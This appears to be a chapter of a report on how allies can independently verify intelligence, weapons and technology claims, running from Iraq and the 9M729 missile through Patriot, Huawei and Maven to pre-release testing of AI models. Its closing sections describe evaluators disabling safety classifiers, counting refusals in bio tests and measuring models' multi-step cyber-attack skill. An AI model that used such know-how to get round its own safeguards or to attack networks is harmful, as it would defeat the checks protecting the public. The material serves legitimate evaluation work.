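Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reported in July 2004. He considered two of the five main informants used by MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, reliable throughout. Their reports on chemical and biological weapons had been less alarming than those of the others. MI6 had withdrawn another informant's reports altogether. Butler called the partner service's reports on biological weapons seriously flawed, but he judged the British claim about uranium from Africa well founded.

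Butler also found that British analysts had been properly cautious about the tubes in their secret assessments. They knew that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the tubes substantially to use them in centrifuges. The public dossier left this out, so Parliament and the public did not benefit from the analysts' caution.

Philip Flood, a former head of Australia's foreign ministry, reported the same month that the evidence on Iraqi weapons was thin, ambiguous and incomplete. Two Australian agencies had assessed it using much the same allied reports, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation had been more cautious than the Office of National Assessments. A second team of analysts can therefore give an ally some protection even when both teams rely on the same sources. The Office of National Assessments had also learned in January 2003 that the State Department doubted the Niger story, but it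 did not tell Prime Minister John Howard, who repeated the uranium claim to parliament the next month.

The Netherlands supported the invasion of Iraq politically but contributed no troops. In January 2010, a commission led by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, reported that the country's two intelligence services had depended heavily on foreign information but had still been more cautious than ministers were in parliament. The commission also found that ministers had picked out the parts of the services' reports that suited a policy they had already chosen.

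### Counting one source twice

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the mobile laboratories exist, or odds of 3 to 7. Two friendly services then report that they do. Each report is four times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they do not. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 twice:

$$\frac{3}{7} \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{48}{7}$$

If the two reports are independent, the probability rises to about 87%. But if both services are repeating the same informant, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at about 63% (odds of 12 to 7) even if eight more services repeat him.

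The government often does not know whether the two reports share a source. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that they do, and that an independent service would report the laboratories 80% of the time if they existed and 20% of the time if they did not. Because the second report would be a copy half the time, it would agree with the first 90% of the time if the laboratories existed and 60% of the time if they did not. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.5, and it raises the probability that the laboratories exist from 63% to 72%.

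The hundred or so Curveball reports all came from one man and should have counted as one source. The evidence for a uranium deal probably had a similar problem. Starting in October 2001, Italy's military intelligence service sent the CIA reports of the deal. These reports apparently drew on the same forged letters that Washington obtained months later.

Intelligence services have good reason to disguise their informants, and originator control makes it hard for two allies to compare what they have received. But an ally can ask whether a report's source has also talked to another service. If the supplier knows, it can often answer without naming the source.

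### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. Inspections ended in 2001. Dutch ministers told parliament that the negotiators had assumed both sides would have destroyed their missiles by then and would not need further checks (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2019). The two sides could have agreed on new inspections but never did, so inspectors had no right to check when the United States began to suspect Russia of cheating.

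The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Missile Misdemeanours* (2019) traces the dispute that followed. American officials raised their concerns with Russia in May 2013 and with NATO allies in January 2014. That July, the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, but did not name the missile. Russia replied that the Americans had presented no evidence. At a summit in Wales that September, NATO leaders called on Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance" but did not declare that it had broken the treaty.

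Washington repeated the accusation for three years while publishing little that anyone could check. In November 2017, it released the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia, which had denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but insisted that its range was legal. The admission was useful to allies because it came from Russia. It damaged Russia's credibility but did not reveal how far the missile could fly.

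NATO's language gradually became firmer. In December 2017, the allies said that a Russian missile raised serious concerns. In July 2018, they said that without a credible answer from Russia, "the most plausible assessment" was that it was breaking the treaty. This wording let governments support Washington without claiming to know whether Russia was in breach. On 20 October, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The British government did not know beforehand what he would say.

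On 30 November, the US director of national intelligence explained how Russia had disguised its tests (Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*). The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. An observer who knew only about the long flight might have taken it for a legal test of a naval missile, and the short flight looked like a legal test of a short-range missile. Together, the two flights showed that Russia had a missile that could fly a banned distance and be launched from a vehicle.

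This argument works only if Russia used the same missile in both tests. Coats gave no dates, exact distances or flight data, so the public could follow his reasoning but not check that step. He also said that the 9M729 closely resembled other missiles from the same design bureau, and that Russia had tested legal missiles at the same site. An independent analyst would therefore first want to rule out that another missile had been mistaken for the 9M729.

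Allies apparently saw more of the evidence than the public did. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (Eckel, 2018) cites a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel that American officials had shared satellite images of a flight and evidence about the companies that made the missile. The House of Commons Defence Committee called this private sharing decisive in bringing NATO to a common position. It wanted the evidence presented at the UN, as the Americans had done with the Cuban photographs, but acknowledged that only the United States could decide how much to publish.

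### What the Dutch confirmed

Three days before Coats spoke, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm the violation. They wrote that Russia had developed the 9M729, was introducing it into service, and had given it a range of more than 500 km (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2018). Eckel noted that this, if true, was the first time a NATO ally had publicly corroborated the American claim.

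Members of parliament questioned the foreign minister, Stef Blok, two days later. According to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019), he refused to add anything because doing so would reveal how the intelligence services worked. Nobody at the meeting disputed the finding. Even De Roon, a far-right member who wanted an independent inquiry into a filmed clash between Russian and Ukrainian ships, said the missile violation was clear.

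Ministers answered more questions in writing in January 2019:

| What members asked | What ministers answered |
|---|---|
| What is the independent confirmation based on? | Analysis of the Netherlands' own intelligence and of partners' intelligence |
| What type of intelligence is it? | Classified |
| How many missiles are there, and where? | Classified |
| What is the range? | Substantially more than 500 km, with no exact figure |
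| Are the missiles ready for use? | Yes |
| What about Russian claims that the United States is violating the treaty? | See the State Department's fact sheet |

The first answer makes the word "independently" hard to interpret. The Dutch services may have had enough evidence of their own, or the crucial evidence may have come from a partner, possibly the United States. In the second case, an outsider who counted the American and Dutch statements as two sources would repeat the Curveball mistake. The Dutch statement still deserves some weight because, after the Davids report, a Dutch government had good reason to fear being embarrassed again by adopting another country's mistaken conclusion.

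The Netherlands offered no check of its own on Russia's counterclaims and cited the United States, the country they accused. Romania was in a better position to check. Russia's main complaint was that American missile-defence launchers on Romanian soil could fire banned cruise missiles, and witnesses told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the Americans could not have brought such missiles in without the Romanian government knowing.

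NATO foreign ministers declared on 4 December 2018 that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. In January, Russia showed foreign military attachés a launch tube and said that the missile's maximum range was 480 km. Most NATO countries did not attend. They would have learned little about the range by going, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, which cannot be measured by looking at a launch tube. Experts had suggested letting the Americans inspect the missile in return for Russian access to the launchers in Romania, but the two sides never arranged it. The treaty ended in August 2019.

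Allies may now have better evidence. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Investigators can examine the debris. A flight that long makes the claim that the missile's range was 480 km much harder to believe, although it does not prove what the missile could do in 2018, because Russia could have improved it after the treaty ended.

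### Two American claims about Chinese AI

CAISI's assessments of Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, are much easier to check than claims about a hidden missile, because an ally can rerun the tests on an identical copy of the model. AISI's measurements of open-weight models in July 2026 show that a second government can run such tests without permission from Washington or Beijing.

AISI and CAISI have worked together and could both be using the same faulty test, so an ally should write some of its own tests as well as rerunning the American ones. The results apply only to the downloaded model, not to the developer's online service.

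The other American claim is that Chinese companies copied American models through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. In a cable on 24 April 2026, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with foreign governments. The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters report, says the cable was meant to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible American follow-up. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

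The report describes warnings for the diplomats to deliver but mentions no server logs or other evidence for them to hand over. Washington may have shown close allies more in private, as it did with the 9M729, but neither Washington nor the allies appear to have said so. The Chinese embassy called the accusations groundless, according to another version of the Reuters report, Newsmax's *State Dept Warns of Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek, Other China Firms* (2026).

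An ally could check some of the cable's claims independently. The State Department claimed that distilled models do well on selected benchmarks without matching the originals' full performance, and that the companies deliberately strip out security measures. Anyone with the open-weight models can test how well they perform and whether they refuse dangerous requests. But a poor result would not show how the company trained the model, or that it removed safeguards on purpose.

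A model's own answers are weak evidence that its developer copied another model. If a Chinese model sometimes says that it is ChatGPT, its developer may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers, but it may also have learned from the many web pages that contain text ChatGPT wrote. Either kind of training could lead to much the same mistakes. DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on web pages and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI.

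In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a longer account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It says they got around American companies' restrictions on access from China by using bulk subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries known as transfer stations.

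The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the token count is not enough to show that. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. However, a small number of good worked answers can make a large difference late in training. To judge how much the copying mattered, an ally would need to know what the companies copied and how they used it.

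The dates in the section on DeepSeek conflict. According to that section, the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, before either model. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may simply have given the wrong period, but an ally should ask them to explain it. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without a secret intermediary because OpenAI had published it for anyone to download and use.

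The rest of the case depends largely on American companies' records. Only the company that runs a model has a full log of the questions sent to it, and that log may show an intermediary's account rather than the customer behind it. Linking the account to DeepSeek or Moonshot takes further evidence, such as payment details, internet addresses or intelligence from inside China. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list models and skills for these two companies but do not publish the records that connect either company to particular accounts.

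OpenAI warned lawmakers about DeepSeek in February, and the White House, the State Department and the three agencies have since made similar accusations. If the government's statements all rest on the same company logs, an ally should count them as one source. The companies also compete with the Chinese firms they accuse, so an ally should allow for some bias in how they describe the damage.

An ally could ask for the logs of one campaign, with customers' personal details removed, and check whether the accounts behaved as the agencies describe. It would still have to trust the company to supply complete and genuine logs. If some of the intermediaries rented servers on the ally's territory, its investigators might be able to obtain records there with a court order. Those records would be independent evidence, though probably of only a small part of the traffic.

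The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to anyone they suspect of distillation, which could also make other checks harder. Automated testing can look like distillation to a developer because it also sends many questions from a few accounts. An allied institute that tested an American model as an ordinary customer might therefore get altered answers without knowing it.

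## Testing military and security products after purchase

An ally that buys a product and runs it on its own equipment has more control over a test than one that sends questions to a model on the developer's servers. The buyer can record how the product performs in real use, compare that with the supplier's promises, and sometimes examine the product's internals. But the contract may forbid the buyer to attach instruments or take the software apart, and it usually lets the supplier keep changing the product after delivery.

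### Patriots over Tel Aviv

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq began firing ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. They were Soviet Scuds that Iraq had lengthened to fly about 600 km, twice the normal range. They tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead fell among a stream of debris. The United States defended both countries with Patriot, an anti-aircraft system recently adapted to intercept missiles. A Patriot interceptor explodes near its target and throws out 50-gram metal pellets. To have a good chance of destroying a Scud warhead, it had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of it.

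On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer of the Patriot missile, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), a review by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, most of them university and laboratory physicists, reports that the Army's official success rate fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992.

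The early figures relied heavily on signals that could appear even when an interceptor missed. Television viewers saw explosions in the sky, but interceptors that missed also blew themselves up. The battery's computer displayed a "probable kill" when the interceptor detonated where the computer predicted the target would be, and it could do so even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) reports that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched were fired at debris or false targets.

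Israel had better evidence. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the committee that Israeli experts, working with people from Raytheon and the US Army, had studied the interceptions during the war. On the first day, the batteries reported hits on missiles that went on to explode on the ground. Video recordings showed some interceptors missing by hundreds of metres. Pedatzur said that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others. In 1993, Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff both said that Patriot had made at most one successful interception over Israel.

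Israeli teams also inspected the impact sites soon after each attack, which was easier because many missiles came down around Tel Aviv. The search in Saudi Arabia was much less thorough. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony for Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes an Army laboratory report based on one engineer's 24 days of work. He reached the sites days or weeks after the attacks, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. His draft covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and a photograph said to show a disabled warhead was of a fuel tank.

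The draft also counted a warhead as destroyed unless someone had found damage on the ground. If every warhead had exploded on landing but investigators had looked for only a third of them, this method would have given Patriot a success rate of at least two-thirds. The Army had other damage reports, so its actual error was probably smaller. But the success rate it reported was much higher in Saudi Arabia, where the evidence was worse, than in Israel.

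Saudi Arabia could have produced more evidence of its own. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service study, reports that Saudi officials announced a joint committee with the Americans to investigate the attacks and the damage, and an inquiry by their own civil defence office. The Army's analyses contained no reports from either. Saudi officials had also said they would limit public discussion and filming of the damage.

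### What counted as a success

The Army counted a "warhead kill" if Patriot made the warhead explode in the air, burn up or fail to go off. It also counted a "mission kill" if Patriot pushed the Scud off course and the defended area suffered no significant damage. Army officials told the GAO that an Israeli assessment had treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. If Patriot diverted a Scud into an empty field and it exploded there, the Army could therefore count a success and Israel a failure.

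The number of successes counted depended on the strength of the evidence as well as the definition of success. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of engagements. For another 16%, the Army was confident of success but had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close to the Scud.

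| Source of the figure | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President Bush, February 1991 | Scuds intercepted | 41 of 42 |
| US Army, April 1992 | Successful engagements, including diverted Scuds | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| US Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed, at any level of confidence | 52% |
| US Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed, with high confidence | 25% |
| GAO, September 1992 | Warheads destroyed, with strong evidence | 9% |
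| Israeli wartime leaders, 1993 | Scuds intercepted over Israel | At most one |

Most of these figures are compatible. Patriot engaged about 44 Scuds, roughly 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. The Army's success rates of 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel imply about 26 successes, or 59% of the total. The GAO's 9% is about four Scuds, and it is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the true rate. The Army's figure for Israel does conflict with the Israeli leaders' account, because 40% of 16 is about six Scuds and the leaders accepted at most one success.

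Israel was not neutral either. It was developing its own interceptor, the Arrow, with American money and had some reason to judge Patriot harshly, but its investigators had visited the impact craters.

### The defence of the Army's figures

Two MIT physicists, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, did their own scoring of 29 engagements from television footage and found no evidence that Patriot had destroyed any warheads. Two Raytheon engineers and a physicist who had testified to Congress replied at length in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999).

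Their best argument was that a successful interception might look like a failure on video. A few pellets could wreck a Scud's fuse or battery without breaking up the missile or changing its path. The remains would still hit the ground at high speed, and an intact Scud carries about 2,300 megajoules of kinetic energy, twice as much as its warhead releases when it explodes. A flash on the ground therefore did not prove that the warhead had gone off. Only eight of the 29 engagements had ended in extensive damage on the ground, and all three writers accepted those as failures.

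They also disputed the "clear misses". A television camera takes 30 frames a second, and a Scud falling at 2 km a second moves about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot that exploded beside the warhead could therefore appear well behind it in the next frame. Postol and Lewis had allowed for this by calling an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. At this speed, subtracting one frame of movement still leaves a gap of at least 140 metres, far beyond the range of the pellets. Sullivan and his colleagues checked this reasoning and accepted it.

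Stein and colleagues replied that the geometry was more complicated because the two missiles could cross at an angle. They added that in two of the supposed clear misses, searchers had recovered Scud debris with Patriot fragment holes or Patriot parts in it. Such debris is better evidence than news footage if it came from the Scud in question. Outsiders could not check whether it did because the Army's scores for individual engagements were classified.

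These objections make the videos weak evidence that Patriot failed every time. They give much less support to the Army's 59% figure, which required positive evidence that warheads had been destroyed. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, offered some such evidence in his testimony to the House committee. He argued that a Scud's explosive could demolish almost any house, so an identified impact without such destruction meant that the warhead had not exploded. This is convincing for a crater in a Tel Aviv street, but it doesn't apply to a warhead that fell unseen in the desert. A warhead can also fail to explode for reasons unrelated to Patriot.

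The Army had also left the scoring to people with an interest in the result. The scorers were officials from the Patriot programme and related offices, and by April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to help with the analysis.

### The fault that Israeli recorders found

The Patriot missile system had no built-in data recorder. External ones were available, but American commanders did not use them for fear of shutting the system down. Israeli commanders attached recorders to some of the batteries they controlled and sent the data to the US Army. The recordings revealed a fault in how the system kept time, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

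The computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. The rounding error was less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick, but it grew for as long as the system stayed on:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Error in the predicted position of a Scud |
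|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 metres |

To follow a Scud, the radar searched a small region around where the computer expected the missile to be next. Israeli data showed that this region had shifted by 20% after eight hours. After about 20 hours, it would have shifted by 50%, and the radar would have searched in the wrong place.

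The Patriot project office received the data on 11 February. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch. They released corrected software on 16 February, but did not work out how long a battery could safely run without it. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been on for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Without it, the crew could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

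### Reading Huawei's source code

A recorder shows how a product behaved under the conditions in which it was used. To look for faults that have not yet caused trouble, or for a deliberate back door, the buyer has to examine the software itself. Britain did this for about a decade with Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, because it was worried about Chinese spying and sabotage. The method would work equally well on an American product if the seller agreed.

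The work took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021), but the centre's staff held British security clearances. From 2014, a board led by British intelligence officials reported on the centre's work each year.

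Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the ones and zeros that the equipment runs. Inspectors at Banbury could read Huawei's source code and look for mistakes, but the telephone networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled. The inspectors therefore needed to compile the code themselves, with the same compiler and settings, and compare the result bit by bit with the installed binary. A match would show that the network was running the code they had read.

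An honest supplier can fail this comparison because a compiler may write the date or a folder name into the binary, or combine the files in a different order each time. The supplier has to remove such differences so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary, which engineers call a *repeatable build*. Until then, inspectors cannot easily tell a harmless difference from a hidden function. According to the board's 2018 report, as quoted by the telecoms industry site Commsrisk, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted a successful comparison for every version of every product in British networks.

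Huawei could not provide this. In 2016, the board said the centre's work gave assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated" (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016)). Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance", partly because the software in use might differ from the software the centre had examined. It also found that Huawei had too little control over third-party software in its products, including security-critical components, and that suppliers would stop supporting some of this software in 2020 (Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*).

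As an example of untidy code, the 2019 report cited one base station's software, which contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss it in another. *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* (Li and Soo) reported that the board again gave only limited assurance but did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. However, a deliberate weakness in code this poor would look much like the accidental ones.

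Even a perfect match would have left some doubt, because it proves only that two binaries are the same. Inspectors can miss a flaw in millions of lines of code. A doctored compiler could also insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture. If the supplier and the inspector both used that compiler, their binaries would match and both would contain the back door.

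Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering. In 2020, the UK oversight board reported a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and said it had not yet seen anything that gave it confidence in Huawei's engineering programme (Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*). The next year, it noted considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years (Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*).

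In 2020, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was that Washington had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology in May of that year. Britain's cyber security centre concluded that it could not vouch for products that Huawei would have to redesign around other parts. British engineers had learned a great deal about Huawei's existing equipment from ten years of inspection, but much less about equipment with different chips.

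### Crypto AG

Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG used them for decades and mostly failed to find what was wrong with them. The CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the Swiss company in 1970. More than 100 countries used its machines, including NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The machines worked, and their coded messages looked random, but American cryptologists had helped to design many of them so that the two agencies could break the code much faster than a customer would expect. To discover this, a buyer needed mathematicians good enough to attack the cipher, because checking that messages arrived intact would not reveal the weakness. A country with such mathematicians would probably have designed its own cipher. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982 and asked the company about its machines. The company sent an expert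 to Buenos Aires, who suggested that the Americans had broken an old voice scrambler and said that the main cipher machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the full story became public only in 2020.

### NATO buys Maven

On 25 March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, reports and other military data on one screen, and uses AI to help staff find targets and plan operations. The system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NATO's technology agency, NCIA. NATO called the purchase one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, and said the system's applications would include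 large language models (DefenseScoop).

NATO has said little in public about how it tested Maven, who can read the system's logs, or whether the alliance can refuse an update. The contract may cover all of this, but NATO did not even disclose the contract's value. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that American commands around the world already used Maven heavily. NATO could learn from their experience, but that evidence would come from the technology holder, and American commands may feed the system better data than NATO has.

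The agency has been more open about a separate purchase, a data platform for air command. It gave contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*, each supplier will install its product inside NATO's own systems for tests against realistic missions. The suppliers will then make final offers, and NATO will choose one. This puts the buyer in a much stronger position, because NATO can compare three products on the same tasks and the suppliers have a reason to answer awkward questions while they are still competing.

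In March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint force command in Norfolk, Virginia, said that the alliance was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. The headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had it (Janes (2026)). As more headquarters plan their work in Maven, it will become harder for NATO to act on a bad test result.

European critics have worried more about dependence and data than about accuracy. NATO signed the contract during disputes with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. In Switzerland, which is outside NATO, an army staff report that became public in December 2025 warned that American authorities might gain access to data in Palantir's systems. Palantir rejects this and says its customers control their data. A buyer can test part of that claim by running the software on an isolated network and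 recording every attempt to send data out, but testing cannot show what an American court or president might order Palantir to do.

Buyers can also have a product's source code inspected. Before Bavaria's police adopted a Palantir analysis system, they had Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, examine its source code. In 2023, the Bavarian authorities said the institute had found no hidden back doors. That result applies only to the version the institute examined, so NATO would need its own inspection.

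### Measuring what Maven gets right

NATO could easily repeat the Patriot argument about definitions. Suppose Maven searches images containing ten missile launchers, finds nine of them, and also marks 40 lorries as launchers. The supplier can truthfully say that the system finds 90% of launchers. An officer checking the alerts will find that only nine of the 49, or 18%, are right. NATO should decide before the test which of these figures it cares about and what score would be good enough.

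Testing also requires knowing what was really there. In a war, nobody may ever learn what was under a camouflage net, but the organisers of an exercise know where everything is. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which directs the alliance's largest exercises, began training its staff on Palantir's Maven system in August 2025 and planned to build it into those exercises (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). If the centre recorded every alert and compared it with the exercise script, NATO would have evidence of Maven's accuracy that does not depend on Palantir. Invented data is usually tidier than real data, so the scores would probably be too high. NATO could partly correct for this by adding old images from real operations in which analysts later established what was there.

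### Why an update can void the test

A test result applies only to the version the buyer tested. The Army changed Patriot's software six times between August 1990 and February 1991, twice after the first Scud engagements, so a success rate for the whole war combines results from different versions. Any change to a binary in Huawei's equipment required a new comparison.

An ally that runs 300 tests on an AI system and finds no serious errors can be fairly confident that the serious error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Those results are weak evidence about any new model the supplier installs later. With monthly updates, the ally would need 3,600 tests a year to keep the same confidence.

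When ordinary software changes, engineers can often retest only the affected parts, because a change to the map display is unlikely to affect the radio link. Retraining a language model can change millions or billions of its parameters, and an improvement in one skill may come with new mistakes in another. The supplier can also replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions without changing what the user sees on the screen. As with tests of unreleased models, the buyer has to know exactly which version it is testing. It can compare files if the model runs on its own computers, but if the model runs on the supplier's servers, it would have to trust the supplier or get cryptographic proof of the model's identity.

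A buyer can reduce the burden of testing updates if the contract guarantees it notice of every change, a copy of the old version, and permission to run both versions on the same recorded inputs. Its staff can then concentrate on the cases where the outputs differ. The buyer has to keep the recordings from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the new version to pass the tests.

Delaying updates to test them also carries risks. The fix for Patriot's clock took ten days to reach Dhahran and arrived a day too late, and a compulsory two weeks of testing would have delayed it further. Buyers can install urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards. But the supplier usually decides which fixes are urgent, and in February 1991 the project office did not realise how urgent its own fix was, even though it had Israel's data.

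## Testing an AI model before its release

In *pre-release evaluation*, AI developers let a few governments run their own tests on a model before the public can use it. NATO, by contrast, could try out Maven only after Palantir had supplied it. Testing before release is useful mainly because the developer still has time to fix a fault or postpone the launch. Britain's AISI is the best-documented example. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or hold back a release, so it needs the developer's agreement for every evaluation.

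### Getting hold of the model

According to CEPA, AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have shared models with it before deployment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. An ally that reads the results may not know what the tester asked for and was refused.

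A government also needs something to offer the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. AISI tested the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, gained some insight into how it worked from talks with Anthropic, but could not run it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the difference mainly to AISI's £100 million of public funding, more than 100 technical staff and good relations with the laboratories. European regulation seems a weaker explanation, since Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice.

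The developer then chooses which version of the model to supply and how much of its reasoning the tester can see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its flagship model in September, shows how much both can vary. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. For two of them it could read the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received an additional "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. In AISI's long cyber tests, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

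### Turning off the safeguards

Testers have to get past a model's refusals to find out how much damage it could do. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* explains that cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards that protect the released product. AISI switches off the developers' *classifiers*, which filter questions and answers, but the model itself may still refuse.

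Refusals can decide whether a model passes or fails a test. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. A tester who saw only that score would have reported that the model was safely below the warning level, but the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's real knowledge probably lies between the two scores, because it would have got some of the refused questions wrong.

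Tests without safeguards show what could happen if the safeguards failed. AISI tests the safeguards separately by trying to get round them. Before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons. CEPA reports that all were fixed before the launch.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's simplest cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could do the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

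When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, it reported 71.4% for that model and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's score is higher than this later figure for Mythos Preview but lower than the earlier one. AISI may have changed the tasks or added runs in between. Either way, a gap of about three points is too small a basis for ranking the two models.

Real attacks use many such skills in sequence, so AISI built *cyber ranges*, or simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

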